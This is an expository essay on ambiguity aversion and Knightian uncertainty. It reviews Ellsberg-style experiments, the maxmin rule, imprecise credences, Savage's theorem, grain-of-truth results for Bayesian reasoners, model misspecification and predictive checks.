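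Suspicion and the maxmin rule can also lead to opposite choices. Suppose a casino lets her toss a coin to decide whether she will win on black (heads) or white (tails), and it lands tails. An employee looks at the coin and offers to let her win on red instead. Under the maxmin rule she accepts, because red has a 1/3 chance and white might have none. If she is suspicious, she keeps white, because the offer suggests that the urn contains many white balls.

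A more direct explanation based on limited computation treats the unknown urn as a *compound lottery*, whose prizes are tickets in other lotteries. The first stage determines the composition of the urn, and the second is the draw of a ball. To *reduce* the lottery, a person multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results. People who can't or don't do this may fail to see that the unknown urn offers an even chance. They would have every hypothesis but not have worked out what the hypotheses jointly imply. If this explanation is right, people should also have trouble with other compound lotteries, including those with stated probabilities.

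The last candidate comes from Solomonoff induction. Suppose a reasoner weighs many programs that predict whether she will win a bet, but has to stop before all of them have finished. Programs with 40% of the total weight have predicted a win, another 40% a loss, and the rest are still running. She can prove only that a full Bayesian would put her chance of winning between 0.4 and 0.6. If she counts every unfinished program as a loss, she values a $100 bet at $40, as she would under the maxmin rule.

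This gives the range of probabilities a definite source, which Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule doesn't. It predicts that ambiguity aversion will shrink as people get more time to think, and disappear when the calculation is easy. But Ellsberg's urns are about as easy as such problems get, and people are still averse to ambiguity there. Counting unfinished programs as losses also becomes unreasonable when the consequences are open-ended. Some program will match everything the reasoner has seen so far and then predict a catastrophe, and under a worst-case rule, it doesn't matter how little weight that program has.

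### Halevy's four urns

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested whether people who avoid ambiguity also have trouble with compound lotteries. His 142 subjects each saw four urns containing ten balls, all red or black:

- an *even* urn, with five of each colour
- an *unknown* urn, in which any mixture was possible
- a *ticket* urn, in which a ticket drawn from eleven, numbered 0 to 10, set the number of red balls
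- an *all-or-nothing* urn, with ten red balls or ten black ones, each with probability one half

The even, ticket and all-or-nothing urns give red a probability of exactly 0.5. Subjects chose a colour to bet on in each urn and then stated the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A computer drew a random offer and bought the bet if the offer was higher than the stated price, so subjects did best by stating their true value. A winning bet earned 2 Canadian dollars for 104 of the subjects and 20 dollars for the other 38.

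On average, subjects priced the unknown urn 17% below the even urn for a $2 prize and 20% below it for a $20 prize. A maxmin reasoner whose probabilities ran from about 0.4 to 0.6 would apply a discount of this size, but the subjects were very different from one another, so the average may not describe any of them.

Of the 23 subjects who gave the even, ticket and all-or-nothing urns the same price, 22 also gave that price to the unknown urn. Of the other 119, only 6 gave the unknown urn the same price as the even urn. Seventeen of the 22 asked for half the prize every time, which they may have calculated or just chosen as a convenient round number, but the association remains without them. Subjects who had taken an advanced mathematics course were more likely to give all four urns the same price (21% against 10% with the small prize, and 40% against 6% with the large one).

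This counts against the idea that people have imprecise credences but handle stated probabilities correctly. Standard maxmin expected utility predicts a low price for the unknown urn and equal prices for the rest, but only one subject fitted that pattern. A version of the theory without stated probabilities makes no prediction about the ticket and all-or-nothing urns. Simple suspicion of the experimenter also explains the results poorly. Subjects chose their own colour, so the experimenter could not cheat them by filling the urn with the other one.

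Halevy sorted the subjects into groups by how they priced the urns with stated probabilities. The average prices for a $2 bet were:

| Subjects | Even | Unknown | Ticket | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | $1.11 | $0.91 | $0.85 | $1.07 |
| 42 | $1.04 | $0.78 | $0.96 | $0.79 |
| 20 | $1.03 | $1.03 | $1.03 | $1.03 |
| 1 | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.90 | $0.90 |

The group in the top row seems to dislike having two stages of chance. Only one stage matters in the all-or-nothing urn, because its contents determine the result of the draw, and this group priced it almost the same as the even urn. The group in the next row priced the all-or-nothing urn far below the even one, so the number of stages can't be what bothered them. Across both rounds, each group had 58 members, but 47 of these people matched neither pattern exactly, and Halevy put them in whichever group was closer.

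Halevy and Vincent Feltkamp developed an idea that could explain the group in the second row. Suppose someone draws two balls from each urn, putting the first back before drawing the second, and pays the prize for each ball of the right colour.

| Urn | Two prizes | One prize | No prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Ticket | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| All-or-nothing | 50% | 0% | 50% |

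All three urns pay one prize on average, but the risk increases from the even urn to the ticket urn to the all-or-nothing urn, so anyone who dislikes risk should prefer them in that order. In ordinary life people often face the same unknown risk repeatedly, as when a tenant chooses an unknown landlord and has to deal with him every month. On this account, people have learned a rule that works well for repeated risks and apply it to a single draw, where it doesn't help. This seems the most plausible explanation based on limited reasoning, because it requires only a habit that saves thought and it predicts the order in which these subjects ranked the urns.

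Later experiments have not settled how closely attitudes to ambiguity are linked to attitudes to compound lotteries. *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum, 2021) cites two experiments with results similar to Halevy's (Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2015; Dean and Ortoleva, 2019) and an earlier one, from 1992, with contrary results. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports that attitudes to ambiguity and to compound uncertainty are closely related, but much less so when the compound lottery has stated probabilities. When those probabilities were simple enough, most of the students and policy makers in the experiment reduced them correctly. If people who can do the arithmetic still avoid ambiguity, mistakes in calculation can't fully explain ambiguity aversion.

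### A bet with only one stage

Fox and colleagues looked for a bet that is ambiguous but not compound. They used a bag of 101 red and black chips in unknown proportion. In the usual bet, a person names a colour and wins if a chip drawn at random from the bag matches it. In the new bet, she empties the whole bag and wins if most of the chips match her colour. The new bet involves no random draw, so someone who avoids ambiguity because she dislikes compound lotteries should prefer it.

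Most people preferred the opposite. Of 200 people recruited online, 113 chose a bag with 50 chips of each colour over both ambiguous bets, and 65% of those 113 preferred the single draw to the majority bet. The researchers repeated the experiment with 567 German students, some of whom played for a €50 gift card. Of the 315 students who consistently avoided ambiguity, 56% preferred the single draw. Of the smaller group who consistently sought ambiguity, 64% preferred the majority bet.

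These results count against the idea that people dislike having two stages, but 56% is a narrow majority, and the results conflict with only some of Halevy's data. The majority bet resembles the all-or-nothing urn because the contents alone decide who wins, so the 42 people who gave that urn a low price would presumably have disliked the majority bet too. Fox and colleagues accept that both experiments are consistent with one model of compound lotteries, in which people are more cautious about the contents than about the draw. They argue that the model fails in later experiments, where describing the same bet differently changed how attractive it was.

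Their own explanation is that people dislike betting on something they could have known but don't. A random draw makes such a bet more bearable, because someone who picks the wrong colour may still get lucky. They tested this with a football match between Cologne and Augsburg. Residents of Münster chose whether to bet that Cologne would win or that bookmakers currently had Cologne as the favourite. They then chose whether to bet that Cologne would not win or that it was not the favourite. Anyone who thinks Cologne is more likely to win than to be the favourite must also think it is less likely not to win than not to be the favourite, so she should bet on the match the first time and on the bookmakers the second.

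Among the 332 people who said they knew nothing about the match, 45% bet on the match both times and 19% bet on the bookmakers both times. Only 36% bet once on each, compared with 65% of the 20 people who considered themselves most knowledgeable. The match involves luck, whereas the bookmakers' favourite is a fact anyone could look up.

### Embarrassment or arithmetic?

Several older experiments that Fox and colleagues describe also suggest that feeling ignorant matters more than the difficulty of the calculation. In 1991 Chip Heath and Amos Tversky studied students who knew a lot about football and little about politics. When these students thought a team had a 70% chance of winning, they preferred betting on the team to betting on a draw from a bag in which 70 of 100 chips won. When the bet was on an election, they preferred the chips. Students who knew about politics but not football did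 the reverse. A credence about a football game is much less precise than one about a bag of chips, so a person who avoided imprecise probabilities would have chosen the chips every time.

Ambiguity aversion also depends on how other people might judge the choice. It grows when observers are present, and it shrinks or vanishes when they can't tell which outcome the person was hoping for. People will also pay more to bet on which of two apples has more seeds if nobody has counted them yet than if someone else has. The arithmetic is the same in each case. Suspicion could explain the apple result, since the person who counted might exploit what he knows, but it doesn't explain why football fans would rather bet on their own judgment than on a draw from a bag of chips.

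The aversion also diminishes or disappears when separate groups value the known and unknown urns, so nobody compares them. Fox and colleagues think the comparison reminds people of how little they know. Halevy suggests instead that people find it hard to price one urn in isolation, so prices from separate groups are partly arbitrary. On his reading, the comparison reveals a preference people already had.

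Worst-case reasoning also has a problem with losses. Suppose a person must accept either a known even chance of losing $100 or an unknown chance, between 0.4 and 0.6, of losing the same amount. Under the maxmin rule she values the first at −$50 and the second at −$60, so she should avoid ambiguity here as well. Yet in some studies of losses, most people seek ambiguity. Jabarian (2022) reports that people may even choose a risky option that is objectively worse than an ambiguous one. One such pair would be a bet on a fair coin and a bet that two balls, drawn with replacement from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black, will match in colour. If the proportion of red is p, the chance of a match is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half, so even in the worst case the urn is as good as the coin. Someone who prefers the coin either hasn't worked this out or dislikes ambiguity even when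 it can't lower her chance of winning.

Limited computation therefore explains at most part of ambiguity aversion. It explains the aversion well in people who also misprice lotteries with stated probabilities, but it does not explain the effects of expertise or of an audience.

### How strong is the aversion?

In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve measured the strength of ambiguity aversion by varying the proportion of red in the three-colour problem. If red is rare enough, even someone who dislikes ambiguity will bet on black. They looked for the proportion r₁ at which a person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, and the proportion r₂ at which she is indifferent between betting on "black or white" and betting on "red or white".

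A Bayesian has r₁ = r₂, and if she treats black and white alike, both are 1/3. Someone who uses the maxmin rule and allows for every composition has r₁ = 0, because black might have no chance, and r₂ = 1/2. Three questions for each person's r₁ and three for r₂ placed each value in one of eight intervals, which gave 64 possible combinations.

To prevent suspicion, the researchers used decks of cards instead of urns, counted the cards in front of the subjects, shuffled them with a machine and played a practice bet in full view. About a third of the observations fell in the four combinations around r₁ = r₂ = 1/3, compared with the 6% expected from random answers. The maxmin rule predicted very badly. In the model that fitted best, people had an underlying preference that treated black and white alike, and their answers matched it 90% of the time if that meant avoiding ambiguity and 80% of the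 time if it didn't. A model with no ambiguity aversion fitted less well, but the researchers could not reject it at the usual 5% significance level.

Binmore and colleagues tentatively attribute this result to their precautions against suspicion. They had no comparison group without the precautions, but they cite an experiment by Briony Pulford in which drawing attention to possible deceit made ambiguity aversion significantly stronger. Their standard was also stricter than usual, because a person had to avoid ambiguity in both kinds of choice to count as ambiguity averse. On r₁ alone, 53% to 73% of the observations would have counted as strongly ambiguity averse, depending on the version of the experiment, which is similar to what other studies report. Many people therefore avoid ambiguity in one question but not in a logically related one, which looks more like an unreliable shortcut than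 a settled preference.

### The price of expecting the worst

Even if few people follow the maxmin rule, there is still the question of whether they should. A simple example shows that following it can cost them money. Sir Percy follows the rule, and he knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. A bookmaker offers him two bets at 50 cents each. One pays $1.10 if the coin lands heads, and the other pays $1.10 if it lands tails.

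Percy values the bet on heads at 0.4 × $1.10 − $0.50 = −6 cents and refuses it. He refuses the bet on tails for the same reason. He would accept both bets together, because he would pay $1 and be certain to receive $1.10. A Bayesian would always accept at least one of the bets on its own. The bet on heads is worth taking if her credence in heads is above 0.455, and the bet on tails if that credence is below 0.545. Every credence meets at least one of these conditions.

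Now suppose the bookmaker will toss a separate, fair coin to decide which of the two bets to offer, and Percy must accept or refuse before the toss. If the first coin's chance of heads is p, his expected gain from accepting is

0.5 × (1.10p − 0.50) + 0.5 × (1.10(1 − p) − 0.50) = 0.05

The unknown p cancels out, so he accepts and expects to gain 5 cents. But if he sees the fair coin land before he decides, he knows which bet he faces and refuses it. Looking would cost him the 5 cents he expects to gain, so he would pay up to that amount to avoid it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers a Bayesian's expected utility if seeking it has no side effects.

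Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as an aversion to information and a sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs. The three-colour urn shows how a person can be forced to choose between such oddities. Suppose white pays $100 in any case, and she must decide whether red or black should also pay $100. Under the maxmin rule she chooses black, which guarantees her a 2/3 chance of winning $100.

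Before the result is announced, she learns that the ball is not white and may change her mind. If she updates every possible composition by Bayes' rule, the chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. Under the maxmin rule, she should switch to red. But a plan to switch amounts to betting on "red or white". At the start, she thought that bet much worse than "black or white", so she would rather not have the news.

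She could avoid this by sticking to black. But if white had paid nothing, she would have chosen red originally and would now be sticking to that. Her choice between red and black would then depend on what she would have won if the ball had been white, even though she knows it isn't.

Marciano Siniscalchi replied in 2009 that these results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Someone who expects to abandon a good plan has a reason to avoid whatever would make her abandon it, much as a person on a diet may keep biscuits out of the house. Information is still useful to her, but getting it means losing her ability to commit herself. This makes Percy's behaviour understandable, and he loses nothing if he can bind himself to accept whichever bet comes up.

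The reply helps less if someone's ambiguity aversion comes from limited computation. A dieter wants the biscuits when she sees them, whereas Percy refuses the bet only because he follows a rule of using the worst probability in his range. If that range comes from an unfinished calculation, the fair coin gives him no new information about the calculation, so he has no reason to give up a bet he was happy to accept a moment earlier.

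## Is anything left of Knightian uncertainty once limited reasoning is allowed for?

The maxmin rule is hard to defend if a reasoner's range of probabilities comes only from an unfinished calculation. Many economists and philosophers think there is a better reason for such ranges, which is that some uncertainty cannot be described by a single probability, however long one thinks about it. The idea goes back to two books from 1921, Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* and John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability*.

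### What Knight and Keynes meant

Knight wanted to explain why some businesses make a profit even where competition is strong. A champagne maker loses some bottles because they burst, but the proportion hardly changes from year to year, so he can include the loss in his costs. An insurer can do the same with house fires. Nobody can do this with the failure of a new product, because there is no class of similar cases whose frequencies would give a probability of success. Knight called the measurable cases *risk* and held that they are "not in effect an uncertainty at all". He argued that profit rewards people for bearing uncertainty that they cannot measure.

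Readers disagree about whether Knight thought people lack probabilities in such cases. By the 1960s Milton Friedman had rejected Knight's distinction, because he thought economists could treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. In 1987 Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell argued that Knight had held the same view, and that by uncertainty he meant hazards that nobody will insure. The economist John Kay, who reviews the dispute, thinks this contradicts what Knight plainly said. Both sides can quote Knight's book, since he also wrote that a businessman estimates the outcome of a decision and then the chance that his estimate is right.

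Keynes held that some probabilities have no numerical value. He also distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the *weight* of the evidence for it. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, quotes Keynes's example of two urns of black and white balls. Half the balls in the first urn are known to be white, and the proportion in the second is unknown. Keynes wrote that the probability of drawing white is 1/2 for both urns, but that the argument for this has more weight for the first.

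By 1937 Keynes had gone further. He wrote of the prospect of a European war, or the price of copper in twenty years' time, "We simply do not know." He added that the need to act compels people to overlook this and behave as if they had multiplied every advantage and disadvantage by its probability and summed the results. The question is whether that calculation is only a pretence.

### The case that nothing is left

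On the bounded-reasoning account, the term "Knightian uncertainty" covers several ordinary limits on what people can work out, mainly failures of prediction and introspection, rather than a special, unmeasurable kind of uncertainty.

In a failure of *prediction*, the reasoner has not considered the true hypothesis, so even a careful forecast may be badly wrong. She can still adjust her credence to allow for what she may have missed, as in the forecast of a cure for Alzheimer's disease. She can also expect her credence to change a great deal, and value new information and new ideas highly. Advocates of Knightian uncertainty recommend much the same behaviour, and she can follow their advice without giving up Bayes' rule.

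In a failure of *introspection*, her evidence may support a precise credence, but she cannot tell what it is. Her intuitions vary with her mood, her memory and the wording of the question. She may readily say that a fossil *Tyrannosaurus* is between 66 and 67 million years old, but that range contains about 500 billion minutes, and she would be baffled if someone asked for the minute before which she is 50% confident that it hatched.

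But suppose her life depends on it. She must name a minute, and an opponent with the same evidence guesses whether the animal hatched before or after that minute. She dies if he guesses correctly. Her best choice is the minute that divides her credence in half, so she should estimate that minute as well as she can. If she can imagine reaching several different credences after more thought, she should use their average.

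According to this argument, every decision is similar, because refusing or waiting is also a choice. A bounded Bayesian may turn down a bet because the person offering it probably knows more than she does, or delay because she expects to learn something soon. But she still needs a credence to weigh refusing or waiting against her other options.

### Radical uncertainty

Kay rejects this conclusion. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), he and Mervyn King argue that the rational response to most questions about the future is to say "I don't know". A classic argument for having consistent credences is that someone without them will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Kay replies that sensible people don't bet on most things. He doesn't know or care which horse will win a given race, so he doesn't bet on it, and no bookmaker can profit from his ignorance.

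He and King recommend asking what is going on, forming a realistic story about how things will develop, and making plans that will survive if the story turns out to be wrong, rather than maximising expected utility. Engineers do this by building systems in separate modules and adding spare capacity. Such a plan is probably not optimal, but, as Simon argued, a good enough plan may be all that anyone can find.

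COVID-19 is Kay and King's best example, because a missing hypothesis doesn't explain it. In their book, published in March 2020, they told readers to expect an epidemic caused by a virus that did not yet exist. Kay still thinks it makes no sense to ask for the probability that a pandemic would start in Wuhan in December 2019. He also objects to averaging over possible credences, because several guesses at the same number are not a probability distribution.

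One of his arguments would also rule out probabilities that make sense. He calls it meaningless to give a probability of 0.7 to Philadelphia's being the capital of Pennsylvania, because it either is the capital or it isn't. But a coin that has already landed under a cup is also either heads or tails, and a credence of 0.5 in heads still makes sense.

Kay's practical advice is stronger. Suppose a health minister can spend £20 million on masks that would prevent £1 billion of harm if a pandemic came within ten years. The masks are worth buying if the probability of a pandemic is above 2%. If she is confident only that it lies between 5% and 30%, she should buy them, and looking for a more precise figure would waste her time. But she may also be considering spare hospital wards that cost £150 million and would prevent another £1 billion of harm. These are worth building only if the probability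 is above 15%, which her range leaves open. Kay's advice to make plans robust doesn't settle the matter, because she could always pay for more protection and at some point has to decide whether the next safeguard is worth its price.

### A future that is not yet settled

Some post-Keynesian economists think uncertainty is a feature of the world itself. In their view, there are no facts yet about the distant economic future, because people will create it through decisions they haven't made. If so, even a reasoner with unlimited computing power and all the existing evidence would have no facts about that future to calculate.

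*Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty*, which introduces work with the economist Roman Frydman, presents a more moderate version. Many economic models assume that the economy keeps the same structure, or switches between a few structures with known probabilities, so rational people in these models know the odds, as they would at roulette. Frydman and his co-author think that innovations and shocks sometimes give the economy a structure it has never had before, and that nobody can objectively know beforehand when this will happen or what it will do, "even in probabilistic terms". They accept that people can foresee that such changes are possible and make probabilistic forecasts about them, but argue that these forecasts are guesses, which no analysis of past data can turn into knowledge.

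This is compatible with having a credence, since a guess can be expressed as a number. But it undermines part of the bounded-reasoning account. If a future event has no actual probability, no hypothesis about that probability can be true, so realizability fails for every hypothesis set, including Solomonoff's. The reasoner keeps only the guarantee that she will never predict much worse than the best forecaster in her set, because that guarantee holds wherever the observations come from.

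Whether the future is open in this sense is hard to know, because a sequence of events that follows no rule looks the same to someone living through it as one that follows a rule too complicated to find. Either way, past frequencies may be a poor guide.

### When the evidence supports no single prior

Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler make an argument that doesn't depend on whether the future is open (summarised in Formenti 2026, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*). A prior can rest on observed frequencies or on a symmetry, such as that of a well-made die. Many important decisions, such as those about war or the economy, have neither. Treating the possibilities as equally likely then mistakes having no evidence for having evidence of symmetry. The answer also depends on how one lists the possibilities. War gets a probability of 1/2 if the list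 is "war" and "peace", but 2/3 if it is "land war", "war at sea only" and "peace". Any particular prior is therefore arbitrary, and it may be more rational to admit this than to choose one for the sake of consistency.

A faster computer would not help, because the problem is a lack of evidence. Solomonoff's prior doesn't help much either, since its weights depend on the choice of programming language. So in this case at least, Knightian uncertainty remains even after limited reasoning is allowed for.

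Philosophers such as Isaac Levi and James Joyce have proposed *imprecise credences*, which represent a person's beliefs by the set of all probabilities her evidence leaves open, instead of a single probability. This distinguishes Keynes's urns, because the counted urn gets exactly 0.5 and the other gets a range.

A Bayesian can also distinguish the two urns. Suppose she thinks every mixture in the uncounted urn is equally likely. If she draws ten white balls in a row, replacing each one, her credence that the next will be white rises to about 0.92, whereas for the counted urn it stays at 0.5. Hill objects that weight will not affect a Bayesian's choices, however she represents it. This is true of a single bet, but not of a decision about gathering evidence. If she may draw one ball before choosing a colour, her chance of winning rises from 1/2 to about 2/3 with the uncounted urn but stays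 at 1/2 with the counted one.

Imprecise credences also face the problem of arbitrary numbers. Nothing is known about the uncounted urn, so the range that fits the evidence runs from 0 to 1. But as Hill notes, someone with this range who follows the maxmin rule would rather bet on black from an urn known to have 1 black ball and 99 white ones than from the uncounted urn. A range of 0.4 to 0.6 avoids this result, but the evidence doesn't support those limits any more than it supports a credence of 0.5. The narrower range might express what she believes, or only how much uncertainty she is willing to tolerate, and we can't tell which from her choices under the maxmin rule. That is a drawback in areas such as climate policy, where scientists are supposed to supply the facts and the public is supposed to supply the values.

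### Does a choice require a credence?

The best-known argument that it does uses Savage's 1954 theorem. He proved that if someone's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one set of credences and one utility function, apart from its scale and zero point, for which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

The axioms include the following:

- *Completeness*: given any two acts, she prefers one or is indifferent.
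- *Transitivity*: if she likes f at least as much as g, and g at least as much as h, she likes f at least as much as h.
- *The sure-thing principle*, which Ellsberg's subjects violate.
- *Independence from the stakes*: which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

Her credences come from comparing bets. Suppose she would rather bet on rain than on a lottery in which 612 of 1,000 tickets win, but would choose the lottery if 613 tickets won. Her credence in rain is then between 0.612 and 0.613. A lottery with more tickets would narrow this range.

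Savage's theorem shows that anyone who satisfies the axioms acts *as if* she had a precise credence, which *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes as "effectively reducing uncertainty to risk". It doesn't show that she has such a number in mind or that it is accurate. The credence in rain that we infer from her choices, for example, also depends on assuming that a prize is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. Choices that fit a credence of 0.5 on that assumption fit a credence of 0.25 equally well if prizes matter three times as much to her when it rains.

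Above all, completeness is a premise of the theorem, and someone without precise credences will reject it. People who have to act must choose from the options they actually face, but they don't need a preference between every pair of acts they could imagine. When the minister buys the masks, she reveals only that she is acting as if the probability were at least 2%. A lifetime of decisions would reveal many such limits, and many different probabilities might satisfy them all.

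A person can also follow a rule that doesn't require a single credence. Under the *unanimity* rule, she prefers one act to another only if every probability in her set gives it a higher expected utility. This rule keeps the sure-thing principle but gives up completeness, while the maxmin rule keeps completeness but gives up the sure-thing principle. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) describes someone with two sets of preferences. One contains only the preferences she can justify, and so leaves many acts unranked. The other is complete and governs what she does, so she can always act without a single credence. When she can't justify taking an uncertain option over a certain one, she takes the certain one.

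So having to act does not imply having a credence, but a reasoner with little time and memory has a good reason to adopt one, even an arbitrary one. Levi's rule permits any act that is best according to at least one probability in the set. Sir Percy, whose coin has a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, could follow it and refuse a bet on heads because the chance of heads might be 0.4, then refuse a bet on tails because it might be 0.6, even though the two bets together guarantee a profit. He can avoid this by treating both bets as one plan, since no probability makes it best to refuse both, but then he has to keep track of every related decision he has made or expects to make. If he settles on a single credence, he can consider each bet separately and will never refuse a whole set of bets that guarantees a profit.

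### Would unlimited computing power help?

Solomonoff induction and AIXI have no limits on their reasoning, yet they still have no hypothesis that describes another reasoner like themselves. This suggests that Knightian uncertainty does not come only from limited reasoning. Adding hypotheses that describe the current reasoner would not be enough if the extended reasoner were again more powerful than all its hypotheses. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, AIXI is not even *limit-computable*, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually converges on its choices.

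Game theorists call this the *grain of truth problem*. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if Bayesian players play the same game repeatedly, and each gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play will approach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can do better by changing only her own strategy. The difficulty is finding a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who expect the others to use strategies from that set.

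Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small set of strategies that contains a player's best response whatever her credences about which of them the other player is using. Two people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, either can gain by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. But if the set also includes "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the set.

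Larger sets lead to a regress. If each player predicts the other by running the other's program, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither finishes. Some programs also cannot be predicted, such as one that checks whether it is more likely to output 0 or 1 and then outputs the other.

The solution uses a hypothetical device called a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability above p?", even if the program consults the oracle. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Asked about the contrary program, it answers yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs each digit with probability 1/2, so neither answer is false. If all the players can consult the same oracle, there is a set that contains every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesians whose priors are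 over that set. Leike and colleagues prove that such an oracle can be limit-computable, which means that a program can approximate it arbitrarily closely, although nobody can tell how close the program has come.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) find that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply a solution for Bayesian players who know what game they are playing.

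Having a grain of truth is not enough for players to play well if they must also learn the rules. Suppose one player wins when two pennies match and the other wins when they differ. The first plays heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds, although she could win every one. But if her prior makes it likely enough that she would never win again after changing her play, she will never try, even though the true hypothesis is in her set. Leike and colleagues show that players avoid this if they use *Thompson sampling*, which makes them explore by picking a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability and acting on it for a while.

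These results show that reasoners of equal power can, in principle, include each other among their hypotheses. To do so, they need a shared oracle as well as computing power, and Wyeth and colleagues concede that their conclusion is natural only if it is natural to give the reasoners one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that this solution is also limited to agents who treat themselves as separate from their environment.

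Whether a reasoner is missing a hypothesis therefore depends partly on how powerful she is compared with the world she is trying to predict. In Keynes's example of the price of copper, a trader has to forecast other traders, who are forecasting her, and a faster computer will not give her an advantage if they all have one.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Formenti uses a threefold division of uncertainty that the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci proposed in 2016:

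- *Risk* is uncertainty about what will happen, given one fully specified probability model.
- *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which of several listed models is right, on the assumption that one of them is.
- *Misspecification* is the possibility that none of them is right.

Formenti distinguishes ambiguity from misspecification by what a person expects to learn. A person facing ambiguity expects that enough evidence would lead her to one of her models, while someone who fears misspecification doesn't take this for granted.

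Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give a rule that treats the two separately. Let Q be the set of models she takes seriously. She also considers every other probability p over the same states, with a penalty that grows with its KL divergence from the nearest model in Q:

V(f) = [minimum over every p of (expected utility of f under p + λ × smallest D(p‖q) for any q in Q)]

The number λ measures her confidence in her models. If it is infinite, she ignores everything outside Q and the formula becomes the maxmin rule. The lower it is, the more she worries about being wrong. The table shows how she would value a bet that pays $100 or nothing, with utility proportional to money.

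| | One model, with a 0.5 chance of winning | Models with chances from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No fear of misspecification (λ infinite) | $50 | $40 |
| Some fear of misspecification (λ = 250) | $45 | $35 |

In the bottom left cell, the worst case is about a 0.40 chance of winning, which has an expected value of $40, and the penalty adds $5. The two aversions have separate effects, so someone could have either without the other. A Bayesian whose average chance of winning is 0.5 would value the bet at $50 in every cell.

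This rule has the same problems as worst-case reasoning, and the theory gives no way to choose λ. It also doesn't allow for events that nobody has imagined, because the penalty is infinite for any p that gives a positive probability to something that every model in Q rules out. If all the gambler's models give zero probability to a die landing on 7, she will ignore that possibility however low λ is.

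But the distinction is useful even to someone who rejects the rule, because ambiguity and misspecification have different remedies. If one of her models is right, she can usually find out which by collecting more observations. If none of them is right, she needs a new hypothesis, because more observations may only make her nearly certain of a false model.

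## How could a reasoner notice that the true hypothesis is missing?

A reasoner will look for a new hypothesis only if she suspects she needs one. Her posterior doesn't show whether she does, because it only measures how probable the hypotheses in her set are relative to each other. To judge the set as a whole, she has to compare the data with what the whole set led her to expect.

The reasoner who thinks that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75 can easily notice that something is wrong, even before she thinks of a fair coin. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, her odds are 59,049 to 1 for 0.75. But if 0.75 were right, she should have seen about 75 heads, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 4.3, so her result is 4.6 standard deviations too low. A coin with that bias gives 55 heads or fewer in about one of every 92,000 runs of 100 tosses, and a coin with a bias of 0.25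 almost never gives as many as 55.

### Predictive checks

The statisticians George Box and Donald Rubin developed general versions of this test in the 1980s. Box's version, a *prior predictive check*, has four steps:

1. Choose a feature of the data, such as the number of heads.
2. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the prior.
3. Simulate a set of data from that hypothesis, as large as the real one, and record the feature.
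4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the simulated feature is as extreme as the real one.

The simulated runs for the coin would cluster around 25 and 75 heads, and only about one in 92,000 would have between 45 and 55. Rubin's version, a *posterior predictive check*, draws the hypotheses from the posterior instead. It gives almost the same answer here, because nearly every draw is 0.75 and a coin with that bias rarely gives as few as 55 heads.

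The two versions can disagree when the prior is broad. Suppose another reasoner treats every possible bias as equally likely, but assumes that each toss is independent of the last. She also sees 55 heads in 100 tosses, but the results switch between heads and tails only 28 times. With independent tosses and a bias near 0.55, she should expect about 49 switches, with a standard deviation of 5. In the posterior check, 28 is therefore about four standard deviations too low. The prior check misses the problem, because about a third of her prior is on biases so strong that 28 switches or fewer would be normal. If she had looked only at the number of heads, neither check would have revealed the problem, because her set contains a bias to fit any number of heads.

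Gelman and Shalizi recommend posterior checks, and they usually compare graphs of real and simulated data instead of calculating a probability. A graph can also show what is wrong with a model. Gelman and Gary King studied how redrawing electoral districts affected partisan bias in American state legislatures. The usual model fits a line relating the bias after an election to the bias before it, with the same slope whether or not a state has redrawn its districts. A graph showed that the slope was much steeper for states that hadn't. When the researchers allowed for two slopes, they concluded instead that redrawing districts mainly reduced bias, whichever party the bias favoured. They had not been considering the two-slope model, and thought of it because they could see how the old one failed.

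Simulating data from a model can reveal a failure that doesn't show up in the model's averages. Some models of social networks matched the real network on average, but the networks they produced were of two kinds, both very unlike the real one. Similarly, if the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, the average prediction for 100 tosses is 50 heads, but simulated runs almost never produce 50.

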